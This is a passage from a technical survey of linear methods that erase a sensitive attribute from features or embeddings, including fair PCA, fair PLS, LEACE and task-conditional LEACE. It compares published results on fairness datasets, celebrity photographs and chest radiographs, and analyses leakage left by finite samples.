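Kleindessner and colleagues also show how to remove only part of the information. They multiply the k ordinary PCA features by a number λ between 0 and 1 and append them to the k fair features. At λ = 0 only the fair features remain, and at λ = 1 the recipient also gets everything ordinary PCA would have kept.

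Between these extremes, the protection works only if the recipient's model is trained with a penalty on large weights, since a linear model trained without one can undo the scaling. In the running example with λ = 0.1, an attacker who fits a model without a penalty still reaches the full R² of 0.32 for gender. A model that minimises the mean squared error plus the sum of its squared weights reaches only 0.012. The mixture may therefore suit an employer who trains the model in-house, but a hospital that shares embeddings with strangers can't rely on it. The spectral method doesn't have this problem, because it drops whole directions.

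### Another method called fair PCA

"Fair PCA" also refers to a method with a different aim. *The Price of Fair PCA* (2018), by Samadi and colleagues, addresses how one projection may represent some groups more accurately than others. It defines a group's reconstruction loss as the group's average squared error minus the error under the best projection for that group alone. The method minimises the larger of two groups' losses, which are equal at the solution. *Achieving Fair PCA Using Joint Eigenvalue Decomposition* (2025) defines fair PCA by this equality.

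Some groups are hard to represent with any projection, so without subtracting each group's best possible error, the method might make the projection worse for one group without improving it for the other. *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (2026) explains that the method's best solution needs at most one dimension more than the user asked for. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) instead weighs the total error against the loss of the worst-off group. Under certain conditions, its solution is ordinary PCA with more weight on some groups.

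A projection can represent men and women equally well and still keep them far apart, so equal representation does not hide the attribute. Kleindessner and colleagues tried Samadi and colleagues' method on the Adult dataset with a target of ten dimensions. The rates at which a linear classifier then predicted high income for men and women differed by 0.13, compared with 0.18 after ordinary PCA and 0.04 after Kleindessner and colleagues' own fair PCA.

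### Income, credit, reoffending and faces

The table gives more of Kleindessner and colleagues' results for a linear support vector machine trained on ten components. The gap is the difference between the two groups' selection rates, and demographic parity requires it to be zero. The sensitive attribute is gender in Adult, age in German credit and race in Compas.

| | Adult: accuracy | Gap | German credit: accuracy | Gap | Compas: accuracy | Gap |
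|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 82.7% | 0.18 | 74.8% | 0.15 | 64.8% | 0.18 |
| Fair PCA | 81.3% | 0.04 | 74.1% | 0.05 | 64.7% | 0.05 |
| INLP | 75.1% | 0.00 | 69.8% | 0.00 | 64.9% | 0.18 |
| R-LACE | 75.1% | 0.00 | 71.0% | 0.02 | 64.8% | 0.05 |
| Always guessing the larger class | 75.1% | 0.00 | 69.8% | 0.00 | 54.5% | 0.00 |

Fair PCA removed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. INLP and R-LACE did poorly on Adult partly because of how they were tested. The data had 97 features, and these methods evidently had to delete directions until only ten were left, which destroyed the label information too.

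Compas had only 11 features, so each method removed one direction. R-LACE and fair PCA did equally well, as expected if both found the difference in means. INLP removed the direction of a single classifier, and the gap did not change.

Fair PCA did not reduce the gap for a nonlinear classifier trained on ten components from Adult. A support vector machine with a curved boundary had a gap of 0.16 after both fair and ordinary PCA. But its accuracy was 93.4%, and on German credit it was 99.9%, far above the 80% that other researchers reached with the raw data. Kleindessner and colleagues probably scored these classifiers on examples used to train them. A classifier that has memorised every label reproduces the gap in the labels, however fair the features are, so we can learn little from these figures about what fair PCA leaves behind.

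The clearest advantage of Kleindessner and colleagues' fair PCA is speed. On artificial data with 800 features, it took less than half a second. With only 100 features, an earlier fair PCA by Olfat and Aswani took more than 2,000 seconds and R-LACE took about 20. For logistic regression on Adult, Kleindessner and colleagues' algorithm gave a similar trade-off between accuracy and parity to a method by Agarwal and colleagues that builds fairness into the classifier's training, but it took 0.04 seconds instead of 4.6. Fair PCA kept all directions but one in this comparison, so the result supports removing the attribute's direction rather than keeping only a few components.

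Finally, Kleindessner and colleagues applied fair PCA to 202,599 photographs of celebrities, using each pixel as a feature. To hide whether someone wore glasses, the map added something like glasses to the faces, which made it hard to tell who had worn them. The same approach worked for beards and moustaches. It failed for hats and baldness, because one could still see that the people in the examples had no hat or were not bald. The researchers suspect the reason is that hats and hair vary too much.

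### Large variance is not the same as useful information

Fair PCA does not use the label y. De-Diego and colleagues object that its components predict y poorly when y depends on low-variance directions.

We can see this in the running example by adding a third feature, x3, with variance 2 and no correlation with x1, x2, gender or profession. Fair PCA can now keep either x3 or the score (x1 − 2x2)/√5, which has a variance of only 1.6. With k = 1 it keeps x3, and the R² for profession falls from 0.18 to 0.

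Similarly, in Kleindessner and colleagues' test on German credit, the linear classifier did no better than always guessing the larger class when given two components instead of ten, even after ordinary PCA. The two directions with the most variance apparently contained little information about credit risk.

### Fair partial least squares

Partial least squares (PLS) is an older method that chooses directions by their covariance with the label instead of by their variance. De-Diego and colleagues added a penalty for covariance with the attribute. Each component of their method, fair PLS, is a direction w of length one that maximises

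(wᵀΣxy)² − η(wᵀΣxz)²,

where η is zero or a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. In matrix form this is wᵀMw, with

M = ΣxyΣyx − ηΣxzΣzx,

where Σyx is Σxy laid on its side as a row. Apart from the scaling and the sign, this is the objective of the spectral method, but with raw covariances in place of whitened ones.

The method finds components one at a time:

1. Find the w that maximises wᵀMw, and compute the score t = w·x for every person.
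2. Regress each feature on t and subtract the fitted part, so that what remains is uncorrelated with t. This is called deflation.
3. Compute M again from the remaining features, and repeat until there are k components.

Deflation is necessary because M has at most one positive eigenvalue when the label and attribute are both binary. No second direction perpendicular to the first would improve the objective until the features change.

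De-Diego and colleagues search for w by gradient steps and argue that fair PLS has no closed form in general. For a single component, the search is unnecessary because M is symmetric, so its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the best w for any value of η.

In the running example with η = 1,

M = [[0, −0.12], [−0.12, −0.03]],

and the leading eigenvector is proportional to (1, −0.88). Other values of η give:

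| η | First component | R² for profession | R² for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary PLS) | x1 − 0.25·x2 | 0.178 | 0.121 |
| 1 | x1 − 0.88·x2 | 0.200 | 0.042 |
| 2 | x1 − 1.25·x2 | 0.198 | 0.016 |
| 10 | x1 − 1.80·x2 | 0.186 | 0.001 |
| Growing without limit | x1 − 2·x2 | 0.180 | 0 |

Raising η from 0 to 1 hides gender better and, by coincidence, also predicts profession better. Ordinary PLS puts too much weight on x1 because x1 has a large variance, and the penalty pushes the direction towards the best predictor, x1 − x2.

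The number of components matters as much as η. With η = 1, the only second component uncorrelated with the first is 0.22·x1 + x2. Adding it would raise the R² for gender from 0.04 back to 0.32, and the R² for profession by less than 0.001. Fair PCA doesn't have this problem, because any combination of its components has zero covariance with gender.

If we add the third feature, x3, to the example, fair PLS gives it no weight in the first component, no matter how large its variance is, because x3 has no covariance with profession.

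### The result depends on the units

Suppose x1 is a length in centimetres and we convert it to millimetres. Its covariances with gender and profession become ten times as large. With η = 1, the first component of fair PLS changes from x1 − 0.88·x2 to x1 − 0.10·x2, written in the old units. The component's R² for gender rises from 0.04 to 0.14, and its R² for profession falls from 0.20 to 0.17, although the data contain the same information.

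This happens because w must have length one. A feature recorded in smaller units has larger values, so the same weight on it produces more covariance, and the method favours it. The spectral method avoids this by whitening first.

Units also matter for fair PCA because they affect which of the scores uncorrelated with z have the most variance, though not which scores are uncorrelated with z. Halving all the values of x3 reduces its variance from 2 to 0.5, so fair PCA with k = 1 keeps x1 − 2x2 instead.

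The usual remedy is to standardise the features by dividing each one by its standard deviation. De-Diego and colleagues did this throughout, and Kleindessner and colleagues did it in their comparison with Agarwal and colleagues' method. In the running example, standardising is the same as whitening because the features are uncorrelated. Fair PLS with η = 1 then gives x1 − 1.56·x2, the same score that the spectral method keeps at λ = 0.5.

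Even after standardising, fair PCA and fair PLS give extra influence to groups of columns that measure nearly the same thing. For example, adding three more copies of x1 to the data has the same effect on fair PLS as doubling the scale of x1, even if every column has variance one. Real datasets often contain such groups.

Full whitening would remove this influence, but it would also give every direction the same variance, so PCA would have no basis for choosing among them. Fair PLS could use whitened features, but whitening is unreliable when there are more features than examples, and De-Diego and colleagues intended their method specifically for that situation.

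### What fair PLS did on data

De-Diego and colleagues first measured the squared covariances of the components with the label and the attribute. On Adult, raising η from 0 to 1 lowered the squared covariance with gender by 65% and with income by only 10%. The trade-off was worse in a dataset on crime in American communities, where the attribute was whether a community was predominantly Black. At η = 1, the squared covariance fell by 48% with the attribute and by 11% with the crime rate. A 98% reduction for the attribute required η = 10, which also lowered the squared covariance with the crime rate by 76%.

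They then trained classifiers on the components. They measured fairness by the disparate impact ratio, which is the selection rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the other group, so 1 means demographic parity. For logistic regression, the accuracies and ratios were:

| | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (gender) | 84.0%, 0.24 | 83.3%, 0.23 | 76.1%, 1.00 |
| German credit (age) | 71.6%, 0.85 | 70.5%, 0.96 | 70.5%, 0.97 |
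| Law school grades (race) | 90.5%, 0.66 | 90.0%, 1.00 | 90.0%, 1.00 |
| Hospital readmission (race) | 62.4%, 0.66 | 61.8%, 0.78 | 60.1%, 1.00 |
| Compas (race) | 89.2%, 0.81 | 89.1%, 0.80 | 89.2%, 0.80 |

These figures give little support to De-Diego and colleagues' recommendation of η = 1 as the best compromise. On Adult, the ratio did not improve at η = 1. At η = 2 it was perfect only because the classifier predicted a low income for everyone. The perfect ratios for law school grades and hospital readmission also seem to come from classifiers that gave everyone the same answer. The most convincing improvement was for hospital readmission at η = 1, where the ratio rose from 0.66 to 0.78 and accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

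On Compas, race was among the most important features in the components at η = 0 but not at η = 1. De-Diego and colleagues took this as a sign that race no longer affected the components. But the ratio hardly changed, presumably because other features still carried the same information.

They also report that on Adult, with two components each, both methods reached full parity, but fair PLS had an accuracy of more than 83% and fair PCA only 76.5%. In the table above, fair PLS has an accuracy of 83.3% at a ratio of 0.23, but 76.1% at parity. Those runs used three to five components, so they make the claim doubtful but don't rule it out. The criticism that fair PCA ignores the label is still sound, since 76.5% is barely better than always predicting a low income.

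### SensorSift: the same objective for photographs of faces

Miro Enev and colleagues at the University of Washington used the objective of fair PLS in 2012, before the method had that name, in a system called SensorSift. It was designed for devices with cameras, such as games consoles. A user chooses an attribute to hide, such as gender, and an app requests another, such as whether the user is smiling. The device then gives the app a few linear scores instead of the image.

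Enev (2014), in *Machine Learning Based Attacks and Defenses in Computer Security*, describes an algorithm that maximises the squared covariance with the requested attribute minus λ times the squared covariance with the hidden one. It takes the leading eigenvector at each step. Before finding the next component, it removes what earlier components captured from the covariance with the requested attribute. It leaves the covariance with the hidden attribute unchanged, so the full penalty applies to every component.

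Enev tested the system on 45,135 photographs of public figures with ten attributes, which gave 90 pairs of one requested and one hidden attribute. The system kept five components and used λ = 1. Enev then used five types of classifier, most of them nonlinear, to predict both attributes. On average, the best classifier for the requested attribute was 6.5 percentage points less accurate than with the original images, and the best classifier for the hidden attribute was 5.2 points more accurate than chance. Keeping more components made both attributes easier to predict.

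These results suggest that keeping only a few components can also protect against some nonlinear classifiers, because it leaves little information for them to use. But other classifiers, rather than people, assigned the labels, so the test measures how well the system hid those classifiers' predictions.

SensorSift did worst when the two attributes were strongly related. Enev found that the correlation between them did not fully explain the losses, which also depended on whether both attributes relied on the same parts of the image. Being male was correlated with having no beard (−0.72) and with being an "attractive female" (−0.66), another attribute in the dataset. But a beard mainly affects the pixels around the mouth, while being male and being an "attractive female" depend on many of the same regions of the face, so they are harder to separate.

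## Chest radiographs: removing an attribute within each diagnosis

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by draining the air through a chest tube. A hospital that shares image embeddings for detecting pneumothorax (y) but wants to hide the chest tube (z) therefore has to separate two things that usually occur together. He and colleagues studied this case with CANDID-PTX, a collection of 19,237 chest radiographs from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand:

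| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 |

Pneumothorax is present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. Anyone who learns the diagnosis can therefore make a good guess about whether the image has a tube, and no change to the embeddings will prevent that. He and colleagues argue that the hospital should instead remove conditional leakage, which is the information the embeddings contain about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

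### Two sources of covariance with the attribute

As with SPLINCE, the covariance between the features and z has one part from within labels and one from differences between labels. The law of total covariance gives the general formula:

Σxz = (1 − q)·c0 + q·c1 + (ρ1 − ρ0)·Σxy.

Here q is the share of examples with y = 1. Among examples with y = 1 and y = 0, the covariances of the features with z are c1 and c0, and the shares with z = 1 are ρ1 and ρ0. The first two terms are the within-label part, and the last is the part due to the label.

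In the running example, 70% of surgeons and 30% of nurses are men, so the part of Σxz due to the label is 0.4 × (0.4, −0.1) = (0.16, −0.04). Subtracting this from Σxz = (0.4, 0.2) leaves a within-label part of (0.24, 0.24). Of the 0.4 covariance between x1 and gender, 0.16 arises only because surgeons score higher on x1 and are more often men.

LEACE removes the sum of the two parts. When y and z are strongly associated, this sum contains a large multiple of Σxy, so LEACE tends to remove label information too.

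### Why features cannot be guarded both ways

Suppose that y and z are associated, and that some new features x′ guard z both overall and within each label. The formula above holds for any features, so it also holds for x′. Overall guardedness makes the left side zero, and guardedness within each label makes c0 and c1 zero. This leaves

0 = (ρ1 − ρ0)·Σx′y.

Because y and z are associated, ρ1 − ρ0 is not zero, so Σx′y must be zero. The features then guard the label as well, and no linear model can predict y from them better than a constant guess. Features that keep any linear signal about the label therefore cannot have both kinds of guardedness.

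The two kinds of guardedness are linear counterparts of demographic parity and equalized odds. Overall guardedness gives men and women the same average score. Guardedness within each label gives male and female surgeons the same average score, and does the same for male and female nurses.

More powerful erasers face the same conflict. When y and z are associated, features that are fully independent of z but keep any information about y must leak information about z conditional on y. He et al. trace this result to research on fair classification.

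If y and z are not associated, the two conditions are compatible, but the first still does not imply the second. Suppose half of the people are surgeons and half are nurses, and the covariance between x1 and being a man is 0.2 among surgeons and −0.2 among nurses. The overall covariance is zero, so LEACE changes nothing, but anyone who knows a person's profession can still use x1 to predict gender.

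### Earlier maps fitted within a label

Researchers had fitted maps within individual labels before. On the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round of INLP within a single profession, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed one mean difference per profession.

Two other methods aim for equal opportunity, which applies equalized odds only to people with y = 1. A classifier must correctly classify men and women in this group at the same rate. Kleindessner and colleagues proposed fitting fair PCA only to the examples with y = 1, so that male and female surgeons have the same average features.

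Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, derived a similar map from a condition on the model. Let u be the average features of one group minus those of the other, among people with y = 1. A linear model with weights w gives the two groups the same average score if w·u = 0. Solving this equation for one weight and substituting the result into the model is equivalent to dropping one feature, xi, and replacing every other feature xj with

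xj − xi · uj/ui.

The paper prints this ratio inverted, but its derivation gives the version here. The dropped feature is the one with the largest difference. In the running example, assuming equal within-label parts, male surgeons score 1.14 higher than female surgeons on both features, so the ratio is 1 and the only feature left is x2 − x1.

Donini and colleagues tested the map with a linear support vector machine. The gap in the table is the difference between the two groups' true-positive rates.

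| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 75% | 75% | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Compas | 73% | 73% | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Adult | 78% | 75% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| German credit | 71% | 69% | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Drug | 79% | 79% | 0.25 | 0.10 |

On Adult and German credit, the resulting classifiers were about as accurate as always guessing the larger class, so their small gaps are weak evidence. The other three results are more convincing because the gap fell by about half or more with no loss of accuracy. The gap did not reach zero, partly because two groups with the same average score can still have different shares above the threshold.

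Both methods ignore people with y = 0. On the radiographs, they would leave the tube linearly detectable in images without pneumothorax. Donini and colleagues left the extension to equalized odds for future work.

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) covers both labels with a single condition on a linear score s:

Cov(s, z) · Var(y) = Cov(s, y) · Cov(y, z).

By the law of total covariance, this means that the covariance of s with z within each label is zero on average across labels. The paper relaxes equalized odds in this way because, under a standard computational hardness assumption, even approximating the best linear classifier whose decisions satisfy equalized odds can take exponential time. If the features, the attribute and the label are jointly Gaussian, the relaxed condition is equivalent to equalized odds for linear scores. Otherwise, a positive covariance in one label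 can cancel a negative one in the other, so the attribute can still leak within both labels.

The closest precedent, from research on transmitting features over noisy channels, is *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026). It fits a separate LEACE map for each label and refits the maps every five passes through the data while the encoder is training. The receiver predicts the label, then applies the map for that label.

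### Task-conditional LEACE

He and colleagues wanted a single map that a hospital could apply to existing embeddings without knowing or predicting each patient's diagnosis. Task-conditional LEACE is the linear map that changes the features least while satisfying

Pc0 = 0 and Pc1 = 0.

The formula is the same as for LEACE, except that the middle step removes two directions instead of one:

P = W⁻¹ (I − Q) W,

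where W = Σxx^(−1/2) whitens the features and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the span of Wc0 and Wc1. The covariance Σxx comes from all the examples together. Fitting the map requires both y and z for each example, but applying it requires neither.

In the running example, suppose that c0 and c1 are both (0.24, 0.24). Whitening turns this vector into (0.12, 0.24). The whitened weights perpendicular to it are the multiples of (2, −1), which correspond to multiples of x1 − x2 in the original coordinates. The map is

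P = [[0.8, −0.8], [−0.2, 0.2]].

It moves the person at (4, 1) to (2.4, −0.6), whereas LEACE moved them to (1, −0.5).

| Map | R² for profession | R² for gender, overall | R² for gender, within professions | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0 |
| LEACE | 0.18 | 0 | 0.04 | 2.5 |
| Task-conditional LEACE | 0.20 | 0.032 | 0 | 1.6 |

The fourth column is the share of the variation in gender within professions that a linear model can explain. Task-conditional LEACE lowers this share to zero without losing any information about profession, because x1 − x2 happens to be the best linear predictor of profession. With other numbers, it would usually lose some.

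The result also depends on the assumption that c0 and c1 are equal. If they were (0.34, 0.14) and (0.14, 0.34), their average would still be (0.24, 0.24), but the map would have to remove both directions, leaving nothing in this two-dimensional example. A 768-dimensional embedding loses at most two dimensions.

### Testing the maps on radiographs

He and colleagues computed the embeddings with RAD-DINO, a network trained on other chest radiographs. They divided the patients into five groups and tested on one group at a time. The hospital received data from 80% of the remaining patients, which it used to fit the map and to train models that detect pneumothorax. The attacker received data from the other 20% and trained models to detect the tube from the erased embeddings. The hospital therefore never fitted the map to the attacker's data or the test images.

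In one version of the attack, the attacker also knows every patient's diagnosis. He et al. scored this version by its conditional AUROC, the probability that the attack ranks an image with a tube above one without a tube when both patients have the same diagnosis. For each attack, they tried a logistic regression and a small neural network and used whichever did better on validation data.

| AUROC | Raw | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
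|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, overall | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnoses | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within diagnoses, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE lowered the linear pneumothorax model's performance by 0.176, while task-conditional LEACE lowered it by only 0.042. The two maps gave about the same protection within diagnoses, with a difference in conditional AUROC of −0.004 (95% interval −0.021 to 0.014). Neither map brought the conditional AUROC close to the chance level of 0.5, because a neural network can use information that linear models cannot.

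Most of the damage from LEACE comes from forcing every linear score to have the same average in images with and without a tube. Pneumothorax is far more common in images with a tube, so a good pneumothorax score should be higher there on average. A linear model can equalize the averages only by scoring images with a tube too low, which makes a treated pneumothorax look more like a healthy lung.

He and colleagues based a prediction on this. Suppose a score separates the two diagnoses by the same distance d in images with and without a tube. Equalising the average scores with and without a tube then requires lowering the scores of images with a tube by βd, where β is the difference between 88% and 11%, or 0.77. This shrinks the distance between a treated pneumothorax and a clear image without a tube to (1 − β)d, or 0.23d.

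For normally distributed scores, an AUROC of 0.886 would therefore fall to 0.61. On the raw embeddings, the linear model ranked untreated pneumothoraces above clear images without a tube with an AUROC of 0.886, and treated ones with an AUROC of 0.949. The AUROC for treated ones was 0.614 after LEACE and 0.887 after task-conditional LEACE. The full forecast was less accurate. It predicted that all pairs of images in which only one has a tube would contribute 0.146 to the loss, but their measured contribution was 0.128.

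The model's possible use of the tube as a shortcut for pneumothorax does not fully explain why task-conditional LEACE does better than LEACE. In comparisons where neither image shows a tube, the linear model reached 0.854 after task-conditional LEACE and 0.808 after LEACE.

The logistic regression attack was slightly stronger after task-conditional LEACE than after LEACE, although task-conditional LEACE is supposed to stop such attacks. Its guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the map, and the hospital had only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax from which to estimate c0. When He and colleagues instead fitted the maps on the embeddings being released, logistic regression scored 0.502 and 0.483 within the two diagnoses after task-conditional LEACE, which is about chance. It still scored 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, so LEACE leaves some leakage even without sampling error.

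Two other encoders gave similar results for the linear pneumothorax model, where task-conditional LEACE avoided about three quarters of the loss. Its conditional AUROC was slightly higher than LEACE's, by 0.025 for DINOv2 and 0.023 for BiomedCLIP. Both increases were within the 0.0785 margin, which He and colleagues had set from how much the attack's score varied when they shuffled the tube labels. That margin is wide, so the size of the increases is more informative than the fact that they fell within it. The researchers had explored this dataset before fixing their hypotheses, so the test is less independent than one on new data.

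### Why overall audits passed

He and colleagues ran two common audits on the LEACE embeddings, which passed both. The first trains a linear model to predict the tube from the data used to fit the map. The model scored exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees, so this result adds no information.

The second comparison is between the attack and what someone could infer from the diagnosis alone. Ranking patients with pneumothorax above those without predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.5 + β/2 = 0.886. The overall attack on the LEACE embeddings reached only 0.804, which seems to suggest that the embeddings reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

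An attack score above the label-only figure proves conditional leakage, because no attack can exceed that figure if the features reveal nothing about z beyond y. A lower score doesn't rule out leakage, since an attacker can be bad at telling the diagnoses apart but good at finding tubes within each one.

The second ability has little effect on the overall AUROC here. If we pick one image with a tube and one without, they have the same diagnosis only about 20% of the time. The other 80% of comparisons depend mainly on how well the attack separates the diagnoses, and LEACE makes the diagnoses harder to separate. The score y − 0.4z in the surgeon example is an extreme case. It separates men and women perfectly within each profession, but its overall AUROC is 0.49.

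The overall AUROC also makes task-conditional LEACE look leakier than the other map (0.857 against 0.804), although the two leak about equally within diagnoses.

Eid and colleagues used the second kind of audit, with accuracy instead of AUROC. On photographs of celebrities, with smiling as the label and being male as the attribute, their attacker was right 54.8% of the time, versus 58.0% when guessing from the label alone. They concluded that the features reveal no more about the attribute than the predicted label does. That may be true, since their maps remove the attribute within each label, but this comparison cannot establish it.

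### Why subtracting the regression on the tube made leakage worse

In *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) instead regress the radiograph embeddings on age, sex and race and keep the residuals. This is essentially Oracle LEACE.

In one set of embeddings, Weber and colleagues reduced the AUROC of a linear model for predicting sex from 0.979 to 0.507, while performance in detecting disease fell by only 1.39%. The AUROC for sex was almost certain to fall close to chance, because they repeated the regression on the test images using the patients' true attributes, which makes every linear score uncorrelated with sex in those images.

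He and colleagues applied this method to the chest tube and measured leakage within diagnoses with a neural network:

| Conditional AUROC | Raw | After subtracting the regression |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 |

The embeddings therefore revealed more about the tube after the regression than before it. The regression subtracts the whole average difference between images with and without a tube, including the part due only to their different diagnoses.

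Suppose one feature is 1 for images with pneumothorax and 0 for all others. Within each diagnosis, its value is the same for every image, so it cannot be used to detect a tube. Its average is 0.88 in images with a tube and 0.11 in images without one, so the method lowers it by 0.77 in every image with a tube, relative to the others. Among images with pneumothorax, the feature is now 0.77 lower when there is a tube, so it can be used to detect the tube perfectly.

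LEACE cannot do this because it never uses a patient's true z. If applied to that single feature, LEACE would make the feature constant. The result for the tube may not apply to age, sex and race. The harm depends on how strongly the attribute is associated with the diagnosis, and these three are probably much more weakly associated with it than the tube is.

### What the hospital gives up

Task-conditional LEACE does not hide the tube from someone who can predict pneumothorax. After the map, the law of total covariance leaves only the part carried by the label:

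PΣxz = (ρ1 − ρ0) · PΣxy.

Any linear score correlated with the label is therefore also correlated with the attribute. In the running example, x1 − x2 has a covariance of 0.5 with profession and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 with gender.

In the radiographs, a patient's diagnosis still helps considerably in predicting whether they have a tube. About 7% of all patients have one, but 39% of those with pneumothorax do. When He and colleagues used the linear model's pneumothorax score to predict which patients had a tube, the AUROC was 0.835 after task-conditional LEACE and 0.569 after LEACE.

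However, LEACE prevents only linear models from using this association. When a neural network was trained to detect pneumothorax from the LEACE embeddings, its score predicted tube status with an AUROC of 0.880. A hospital that wants recipients to detect pneumothorax accurately has to accept that they can infer something about tubes from the result.

An employer may reasonably choose differently, because hiding gender within each profession would still let a model select more men as surgeons if more surgeons are men. Someone who wants demographic parity would also want to remove the gender information that comes from profession. The guarantee also covers only the chosen label. If recipients use the embeddings to detect rib fractures instead, a linear classifier may still be able to detect which patients with the same fracture status have a tube.

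### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

The radiographs provide only one pair of label and attribute, and the association between them is unusually strong. He and colleagues therefore repeated the study on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs, using 85 pairs of attributes and four encoders. They explored the data with 20% of the people and did not use the rest until the main experiment. The magnitude of the association β ranged from about zero, for narrow eyes and sideburns, to 0.684, for smiling and high cheekbones.

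Conditional leakage remained after LEACE in every encoder. The conditional AUROC, averaged over the pairs, was still between 0.86 and 0.90, and LEACE removed less than a tenth of the leakage measured on the raw embeddings. Nearly all of the remaining leakage was nonlinear. For CLIP, a logistic regression given the label reached an average AUROC of only 0.579, and 0.619 among the third of pairs with the strongest associations.

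The overall audits were less misleading here than on the radiographs. After LEACE, the overall AUROC exceeded the conditional AUROC by only about 0.003 on average. The difference was larger for pairs of attributes that were more strongly associated, although much of that trend came from one pair, smiling and high cheekbones.

He and colleagues had predicted, as one of their main hypotheses, that task-conditional LEACE would reduce the linear model's loss across all 85 pairs in comparisons between photographs that differ in the attribute. The loss did fall, from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007 depending on the encoder, but the hypothesis failed because the reduction was not statistically significant after a correction for running twelve tests. The correction raised the p-values from 0.014–0.039 to 0.056–0.109, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

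Almost all of the benefit came from the third of pairs with the strongest associations, where the absolute value of β averaged 0.23. There, task-conditional LEACE avoided about two thirds of this loss. In the middle third it made almost no difference. In the third with the weakest associations it did worse than LEACE by less than 0.001, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one and there is hardly any label-carried part to preserve. Task-conditional LEACE had a slightly lower conditional AUROC than LEACE in all three groups, so its better label predictions did not come with more conditional leakage.

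Before erasing anything, a hospital can estimate whether the choice of map matters. On the raw CelebA embeddings, the forecast based on β explained 92% to 96% of the variation in this loss between pairs. The forecast works only for recipients who use linear models, and it greatly overestimates the loss for neural networks.

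## Covariances estimated from a finite sample

Choosing P so that PΣxz = 0 requires knowing Σxz, which in practice must be estimated from a sample. The new features then have zero covariance with z in that sample, but only approximately zero covariance among people outside it.

In the running example, the average man is 1.6 higher than the average woman on x1 and 0.8 higher on x2. If the differences in a sample of 400 people are 1.7 and 0.7, LEACE removes the direction (1.7, 0.7) and keeps multiples of x1 − 2.43·x2 instead of x1 − 2·x2. In the population, this score still has a covariance of 0.4 − 2.43 × 0.2 = −0.086 with gender and an R² of 0.003.

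The sampling error in the estimated direction is negligible with two features, because the estimate can deviate from the true direction along only one perpendicular axis. With 768 features there are 767 such axes, and the errors along them add up.

### How much remains on new data

He and colleagues estimate the remainder in whitened coordinates, where each feature has a variance of about one within each group. Let δ be the true difference between the groups' average features, and let n₀ and n₁ be the group sizes. The estimated difference is δ + ξ, where ξ is sampling noise. The average of n₁ values with variance one has variance 1/n₁, so each coordinate of ξ has variance 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

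The map removes the direction of δ + ξ. The true difference δ equals (δ + ξ) − ξ, and the map sends the first part to zero. All that remains is the part of −ξ perpendicular to the removed direction. With d features, this part has d − 1 coordinates, so its squared length is about

(d − 1)(1/n₀ + 1/n₁).

The true difference no longer appears in this expression, so a very strong signal leaves no more behind than a moderately strong one.

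For d = 768 and 5,000 examples per group, the remaining squared distance between the groups' averages is 767 × 0.0004 = 0.31, so the averages are still √0.31 = 0.55 standard deviations apart along one direction. If the features are normally distributed, a score along that direction has an AUROC of about 0.65. Lowering the AUROC to 0.55 would take about 49,000 examples per group.

An attacker can reach an AUROC of 0.65 only by knowing the direction of the difference between the group means, which depends on the noise in someone else's sample. A real attacker has to estimate that direction from their own labelled examples, which adds noise of the same kind. With 1,000 examples per group, the squared length of the attacker's noise is 1.53, five times that of the difference they are looking for. Using their estimated difference in means as the score then gives an AUROC of 0.56, compared with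 0.61 for 5,000 examples per group. On the celebrity photographs, He and colleagues' linear attackers reached between 0.54 and 0.55 on new people.

The formula assumes that the true difference is large compared with the noise. More generally, if the true difference has squared length S and the noise has squared length N, removing the estimated direction leaves a squared difference of about SN/(S + N). For a weakly encoded attribute with S = 0.1 and N = 0.31, the estimated direction is mostly noise, so about three quarters of the squared difference remains.

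A rare group causes the same problem because its term dominates 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, so collecting more examples from the common group would hardly help. If 9,900 of the 10,000 examples come from one group and 100 from the other, N rises from 0.31 to 7.7. If S is 2, an attacker who knows the best direction then has an AUROC of 0.84 before the edit and 0.81 after it.

This probably explains why task-conditional LEACE left more linear leakage than LEACE among the radiographs without pneumothorax, few of which show a tube. In this group, logistic regression detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.651 after task-conditional LEACE and 0.608 after LEACE. LEACE estimates its one direction from all the images with a tube.

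Incomplete removal also destroys less label information, which helps explain why the forecast for the radiographs overestimated the loss from LEACE. He and colleagues checked the forecast on simulated data with 64 features. Its average error was 0.003 with 40,000 examples. With about 31 examples per feature, it overestimated the loss by 0.017 to 0.029, but adding the measured difference in group averages reduced the error to between 0.001 and 0.003.

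Methods that remove only part of the information have the same difficulty. Sadeghi and colleagues computed their bounds on the adversary's error from training data. On test data, varying λ no longer moved the error across the whole range between those bounds.

### Experiments with samples of different sizes

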